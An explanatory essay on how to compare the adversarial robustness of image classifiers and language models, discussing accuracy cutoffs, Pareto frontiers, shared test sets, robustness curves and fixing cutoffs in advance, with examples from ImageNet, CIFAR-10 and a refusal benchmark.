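The finding about robustness is better supported than the one about clean accuracy, because robust accuracy under AutoAttack ranges from 38.8% to 61.4%, more than twice the range of clean accuracy. Reznik and colleagues write that their results do not suggest that more robust models are better aligned with people, which is fair. They also infer that further progress on RobustBench should not by itself be expected to improve alignment, but 17 models can't safely support that inference, since a modest positive link would fit the data too. Their main result, that all 17 models predicted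 people's choices less well than other people did, doesn't depend on any of these correlations.

A wider range of accuracy isn't always an improvement. Adding a few constant classifiers, which would agree with people's two-way choices about half the time, would create a positive correlation between clean accuracy and agreement. That correlation would show only that classifiers that ignore the picture do badly on both measures.

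### Eighteen ImageNet models from 2018

An early study of the trade-off between accuracy and robustness shows how much can depend on a few inaccurate models. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested 18 networks without defences, from AlexNet (2012) to NASNet (2017). They used the same 1,000 ImageNet pictures for every network and left out the ones that the network got wrong. For each remaining picture, they looked for the smallest change that made the network give a randomly chosen wrong label. A larger average change means a more robust network.

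AlexNet, with 56.9% clean accuracy, was the most robust. Su and colleagues summarised the trade-off with a line:

average ℓ∞ change = (2.9 × ln(error rate) + 6.2) / 100.

On the fitted line, halving a network's error rate (one minus its clean accuracy) lowers the change needed to fool it by 0.02, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. The predicted change is 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet, the most accurate network at 82.7%. Su and colleagues concluded that better accuracy generally reduces robustness.

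"Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?" fits its line to only six of the 18 networks: AlexNet, VGG 16, VGG 19, ResNet-v2-152, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet. These form the Pareto frontier, meaning that no other network beats any of them on both accuracy and robustness. Along a frontier, robustness has to fall as accuracy rises, because a network that was better on both would exclude the other. Choosing these networks therefore guaranteed a downward slope, and only its steepness and shape are findings. In the invented example, the frontier consists of A, B and C, the same three models that an 80% cutoff leaves, and the correlation between their accuracy and robustness is −0.96.

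The networks off the frontier fit the trade-off less well. A small MobileNet with 59.1% clean accuracy was more vulnerable than AlexNet on every measure, although the two are almost equally accurate. Among the ResNets, the deeper networks were more accurate and also slightly more robust to ℓ∞ changes. Their clean accuracy rose from 75.6% at 50 layers to 77.8% at 152.

A cutoff would have removed the following:

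| Cutoff | Networks left | Frontier networks left | Lowest clean accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 6 | 41.5% |
| 50% | 17 | 6 | 56.9% |
| 60% | 15 | 5 | 69.8% |
| 75% | 9 | 3 | 75.6% |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 80.2% |

A 60% cutoff would exclude AlexNet and two MobileNets, leaving a VGG network as the most robust model. It would also shorten the fitted line by 44%, measured along the logarithm of the error rate. The excluded models include some of the best evidence that accuracy trades off against robustness (AlexNet) and some of the best evidence against it (the MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy). An 80% cutoff would leave only two points on the frontier, so a line would fit them exactly whatever their values.

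No single cutoff is obviously right, because the choice depends on the purpose of the study. AlexNet was the best image classifier of 2012. It picks the right one of 1,000 classes more than half the time, so it isn't useless in the way that a constant classifier is. By 2018, though, no one choosing a network for accuracy would have considered it. A study of how robustness changed over the history of the field has to include AlexNet, but one that advises people on which network to use can leave it out.

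### Language models that refuse harmful requests

Howe and colleagues faced this choice in their study of whether larger language models are harder to attack. Besides the six classification tasks, they tested Qwen2.5 models on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests. A refusal counts as correct, and another language model judges whether the model refused. Without an attack, the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) refused 55.6% of the requests at worst, and the largest (14 billion) refused 98.1%. Only the models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters exceeded 90%.

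Howe and colleagues reported all the sizes without imposing a cutoff. They found that larger models withstood the attack better on this task, which they attributed to the safety training these versions had received. A 90% cutoff would have left only three models and narrowed the range of sizes from 28-fold to less than fivefold. Three models would fall in that order by chance one time in six.

They gave the result a minor role and relied mainly on classification, where even the smallest models were accurate on most tasks before an attack. Switching to an easier task is sometimes better than excluding models, because weak and strong models can then be compared on roughly equal terms. But the easier task may not be the one people care about, since most chatbot users are interested in what the chatbot writes rather than how well it sorts emails.

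Another problem with a cutoff on the refusal rate is that a model that refuses everything would always pass. Every request in the test is harmful, so refusing is always correct and the chance baseline is 100%. The tester therefore also needs a limit on refusals of harmless requests, as with classifiers that guard chatbots.

The weak models are also hard to compare with the strong ones because the attack success rate on this task is measured only on requests that the model refused before the attack. These can be as few as 55.6% of the requests for the smallest model, but are nearly all of them for the largest. The requests that the smallest model refused are probably the most blatantly harmful ones.

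### Testing every model on the same inputs

A tester can also keep only the inputs that every model classifies correctly before the attack, instead of removing weak models. Every model then has 100% clean accuracy on the remaining inputs, so its robust accuracy equals its conditional robustness, and no model gets a higher score because it was tested on easier pictures than the others.

Su and colleagues repeated their main tests on the 327 pictures that all 18 networks labelled correctly, and they report that the trends were consistent with the main results. If the networks had made their mistakes independently, only about two pictures in 1,000 would have qualified, so the networks find many of the same pictures easy.

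For ℓ2 changes, the fitted line was about a fifth less steep on the shared pictures, so easy pictures may explain a small part of the apparent trade-off. The ℓ∞ lines are harder to compare. The equation given for the shared pictures is identical to the one for a separate experiment with a different target label, so one of them may be a copying error.

AlexNet's high half-distortion in the later ROBIC benchmark might have come from AlexNet getting mainly easy pictures right. The 2018 tests make this explanation less likely, because the trend remained when every network was limited to the same pictures. They don't settle the question for ROBIC, which used different attacks.

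The shared set can't be larger than the number of pictures that the least accurate model gets right, so one weak model can rule out most of the pictures. In the 2018 study, the least accurate model was a MobileNet with 41.5% clean accuracy, which would be expected to get about 415 of 1,000 pictures right. It alone would rule out about 585, and the other 17 models together would rule out only about 88 more.

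For the five invented models and 1,000 test pictures, the shared set has at most 450 pictures, because E gets only 450 right, and it could be empty. Without D and E, it has between 670 and 840. The lower figure applies if no two of A, B and C get the same picture wrong, and the higher one if A and B only make mistakes on pictures that C also gets wrong.

If one of the models is a constant classifier that always answers "cat", the shared set contains only cats, at most 100 of the 1,000 pictures, and the test measures how robust the other models are on cats. If another model always answers "ship", the shared set is empty. The method therefore needs its own minimum clean accuracy, though a modest one is enough.

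Even with good models, the shared pictures are easier than average. A result on them may not hold for harder pictures, where the more accurate model has its advantage. A new model that correctly classifies 300 difficult pictures that all its rivals get wrong gets no credit for them. The shared set can show whether one model's correct answers are easier to overturn than another's, but not which model is right more often under attack.

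### Plotting both accuracies

A chart with clean accuracy on one axis and robust accuracy on the other needs no cutoff. Croce and colleagues drew one for 54 CIFAR-10 models and marked those trained with extra data. Extra data raises both accuracies, so without the marks a reader could credit the training method for gains that came from the data. They concluded from the chart that extra data eases the trade-off between the two accuracies, but that all highly robust models of the time still had noticeably lower clean accuracy than ordinary ones.

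A chart also shows whether a cutoff would do harm. In the invented example, B and C beat D and E on both accuracies, so nobody has a reason to choose D or E. Cutoffs of 50% or 80% remove only such models, but the 85% cutoff also removes C, which is on the frontier. If all mistakes are equally bad, A is the best choice when attackers alter less than 30% of the inputs, B is best between 30% and 67%, and C is best above 67%. The 85% cutoff would therefore withhold the best model from the users who face the most attacks.

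The frontier also has a weakness in that a tiny difference in accuracy can put a model on it. A model with 95.1% clean and 5% robust accuracy would join it because its clean accuracy is a tenth of a point higher than A's, even though random error on 1,000 pictures is many times larger than that.

### Robustness curves

A chart of two accuracies still depends on one perturbation budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, recommend drawing a robustness curve, which shows robust error at every budget:

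R(ε) = share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong under some change of size at most ε.

At ε = 0, the input can't be changed, so R(0) is the ordinary error rate, or one minus clean accuracy. A cutoff on clean accuracy uses only this end of the curve, while a leaderboard uses a single point at a larger ε.

The ranking can differ at each point. Risse and colleagues compared five ways of training a small four-layer CIFAR-10 network: ordinary training; adversarial training; KW, which trains on a guaranteed bound on the loss; and MMR+AT and MMR-UNIV, which push the decision boundary away from the training images. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD, converted from their error rates.

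| Budget ε | Ordinary | Adversarial | KW | MMR+AT | MMR-UNIV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 40% | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 1% | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
| 8/255 | 0% | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a budget of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. At 8/255 it scores 8% and MMR-UNIV scores 9%, both below the 10% that a constant classifier scores, so their order is no reason to prefer either. Risse and colleagues count this drop below MMR-UNIV as one of the changes in ranking. KW overtaking adversarial training at 4/255 is a much better example, since both are well above the chance baseline there.

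Risse and colleagues also prove that, for any two separate sets of budgets, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier has the lower error at every budget in the first set and the other has the lower error at every budget in the second. Of 22 robustness papers from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for a single budget, which can't show whether the ranking changes at other budgets, and only five examined a full range.

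A curve can also show that a model has adapted to the test. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the rate at which one trained network's error rose changed around the budget used in its training. Risse and colleagues suggest that the training may have moved the decision boundary only just beyond the tested distance.

Curves make a special rule for weak models unnecessary, because the left end shows their low clean accuracy. Suppose the accuracy of models A and E fell in straight lines from their clean values through their values at 8/255. A would start 50 points ahead, and the lines would cross between 9/255 and 10/255, at about 31% accuracy. At larger budgets, E would be more robust, although it is a much worse classifier on ordinary pictures. Readers who see the whole curve can judge whether budgets that large matter.

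Curves take more computation, since a strong attack has to run at many budgets or search for the smallest successful change. They may also understate the error, like any result from an attack. Curves that cross don't give a single ranking, so anyone who needs one still has to decide which budgets matter.

### Several cutoffs, or one chosen in advance

When a comparison needs a cutoff, repeating the analysis with other cutoffs shows how much the result depends on that choice. In the invented example, C has the highest robust accuracy at every cutoff up to 84%. This statement is more useful than the result at 80% alone because readers who prefer a different minimum can apply it too. No such statement is possible for conditional robustness, because the winner changes whenever the cutoff excludes another model. Among the 17 ImageNet models, the same network wins at every cutoff up to 79%, but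 the correlation keeps the same sign only up to about 75%.

A tester who picks the cutoff after seeing the results can choose the winner. E wins on conditional robustness with no cutoff, and D wins with a cutoff of 50%. C wins on robust accuracy with no cutoff, B wins with a cutoff of 85%, and A wins with a cutoff of 90% because it is the only model left. Each choice sounds reasonable, and a reader who sees only one can't tell that the tester had others.

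Fixing the cutoff before running any attacks prevents this. The tester can still measure clean accuracy first, because that requires no attack, and set the cutoff in a natural gap between usable and unusable models. In the invented example, the gap between D at 62% and C at 84% would be an obvious place, and any cutoff within it gives the same three models. A cutoff in a gap also keeps random error from deciding which models are included.

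Choosing the cutoff blind is a weak protection for models on a public leaderboard, since their robust accuracies are already known. Results at several cutoffs are then more convincing than a promise that the choice was blind. Naming the excluded models also helps, as Reznik and colleagues do for the seven they dropped. They left out Swin-L, the most robust of the networks used to make their pictures, whose robust accuracy of 62.3% was higher than that of any of the 17 models they kept. They give its scores and their reason for excluding it, so a reader can put it back and see what changes.
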